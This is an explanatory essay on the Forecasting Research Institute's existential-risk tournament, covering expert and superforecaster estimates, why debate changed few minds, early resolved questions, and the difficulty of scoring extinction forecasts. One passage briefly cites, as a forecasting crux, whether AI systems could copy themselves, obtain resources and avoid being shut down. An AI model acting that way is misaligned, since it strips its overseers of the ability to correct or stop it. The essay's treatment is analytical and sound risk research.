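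The results appeared in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute summarized them in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
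| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by engineered diseases | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In the last three rows, the only experts counted are those in the field concerned. The two groups differed most on AI in percentage points, but proportionally they differed most on engineered diseases, where the experts' figure was 100 times higher.

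People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. An engineered virus and a nuclear war have little in common physically, so the estimates probably reflect both knowledge about each danger and a general view of how fragile humanity is.

The experts were also an unusual sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider preventing extinction a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 6% is therefore the median estimate of experts willing to spend months debating extinction, and other specialists might have given a different answer.

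In a separate survey of the public, people who had to answer in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the format probably affected them less, but the tournament did not test this. The example odds that survey respondents saw may also have influenced their answers.

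Researchers still use the results despite these weaknesses. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating the future risk of biological catastrophes, while acknowledging that the forecasts may be wrong. The tournament can be the best available source and still be a poor one, since the main alternatives are individual opinions and smaller surveys.

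### Why debate changed so few minds

After four months of discussion, hardly any participants had changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, as people may do when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

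Some participants blamed the format. They had to argue through written comments, often with strangers, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies.

Another, less critical explanation is that people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly will stay far apart if they start far apart and the evidence they share is weak. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose both groups accept new evidence that is four times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The worried group should move to 50% and the sceptics only to about 0.5%. To reach 20%, the sceptics would need evidence that is about 200 times as probable if the danger is real.

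The 22 participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that even this answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their views of the risk on average, so they expected to go on disagreeing after seeing the same events.

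### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts.

Both groups underestimated AI. An AI system achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

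Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat the simple rule that nothing would change or the rule that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

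The results on AI are a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of progress. If the four tests were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, but faster general progress would raise all four scores, so the real ratio must be much lower. The ratio also does not carry over directly to extinction, which depends on what AI systems do as well as on how quickly they improve. The participants who were most and least worried about AI had given similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term questions, so most of the early answers could not show which group was right about 2100.

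The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to believe. They found no significant relationship between how accurate participants were and how much risk they had predicted. More answers will arrive in 2030, but they won't show whose estimates to believe either if the two sides expect the same things to happen until then.

### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

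Tournaments usually grade forecasts with a Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 6% chance will score 0.0036, and one who gave it 1% will score 0.0001. If humanity dies out, the scores would be 0.88 and 0.98, but nobody would be there to calculate them.

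A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if people survive, which removes the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 6%. If every outcome counted, she could expect a score of 0.0564 by saying so and 0.06 by saying zero. Lower scores are better, so she would do best to be honest. When only survival counts, saying zero always gives her the best score. Prediction markets have the same problem. Beard and colleagues note that the forecasting site Metaculus has a question on human extinction that cannot reward forecasters, so it asks them to answer in good faith.

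Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. It would be 99% likely if the superforecasters are right and 94% likely if the experts are. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then give the superforecasters' view a probability of about 51%.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome isn't available. The organisers divide good forecasters into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and give larger prizes for closer predictions. They can calculate the scores the same day, even for questions about the next century.

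Rewarding people for giving matching estimates might encourage laziness. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick internet search suggests 100 million, and careful work leads to 500 million. If all three say zero, they all win, and none of them gains by doing more work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works carefully, they can match her only by working carefully too. This also assumes that everyone who works carefully will arrive at the same answer.

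A forecaster who knows something that the other team does not would also do better to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That chance would be higher if they all read the same sources.

Researchers tested the method on questions with answers that could be checked. Forecasters scored on how well they predicted one another's forecasts were as accurate as forecasters scored against real events, and both groups did better than people who had no reward for accuracy. In a second study, two teams of superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19, and the teams largely agreed.

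That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work harder, and some evidence that the work leads them to the truth when good information exists. But careful people may disagree about extinction risk, as the tournament showed, and if they agree, they may share a mistake. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth. A forecaster who is convinced the risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 1% earns the most by writing 1%.

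According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction and catastrophe. They may have been better judges in general. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a fairly typical view will tend to predict other people's forecasts well without knowing more about the danger.

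### An objection to the whole approach

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk relies too much on speculation and on numbers that make it look objective. They say researchers prioritise hazards such as AI partly because they can tell a more complete story about how these would kill everyone. They predict that a field which looks for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". This is a serious concern because the experiments on detail show that a complete story can seem more probable than a vague one even when it is less probable.

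They also object to studying hazards one at a time. Disaster researchers consider the hazard itself, but also how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption could cause a catastrophe if it cut off infrastructure that much of the world relies on. A list of hazards has no obvious place for such a case, and the experiment with the car suggests that readers will allow too little for what the list omits.

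Cremer and Kemp's main example of a misleading number is Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk. They say it is unclear how anyone could check its accuracy, and that the media have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, although it also covers other existential catastrophes. They think such figures can make personal intuitions appear scientific.

Several years before this version of their argument, Beard and colleagues had made the case for estimating probabilities. Governments have to choose which dangers to spend money on, and a precaution against one danger sometimes increases another, so they need some idea of how likely each danger is. Stating a probability also makes it easier for other people to see where they disagree.

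Cremer and Kemp's own proposals have the same problem. Instead of asking whether something is an existential risk, they would ask how much it raises the overall likelihood of human extinction, which also requires a judgement of probability. They suggest ignoring dangers below a threshold of plausibility, but somebody would have to judge which dangers those are. Favouring hazards with plenty of data would also favour old hazards over new ones.

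Their criticism is a better argument against how people present estimates than against making them. If a forecaster writes only "6%", readers cannot tell whether she would have said 2% on another day or if the question had been worded differently. They would learn much more from a range, her reasons, and the evidence that would change her mind.
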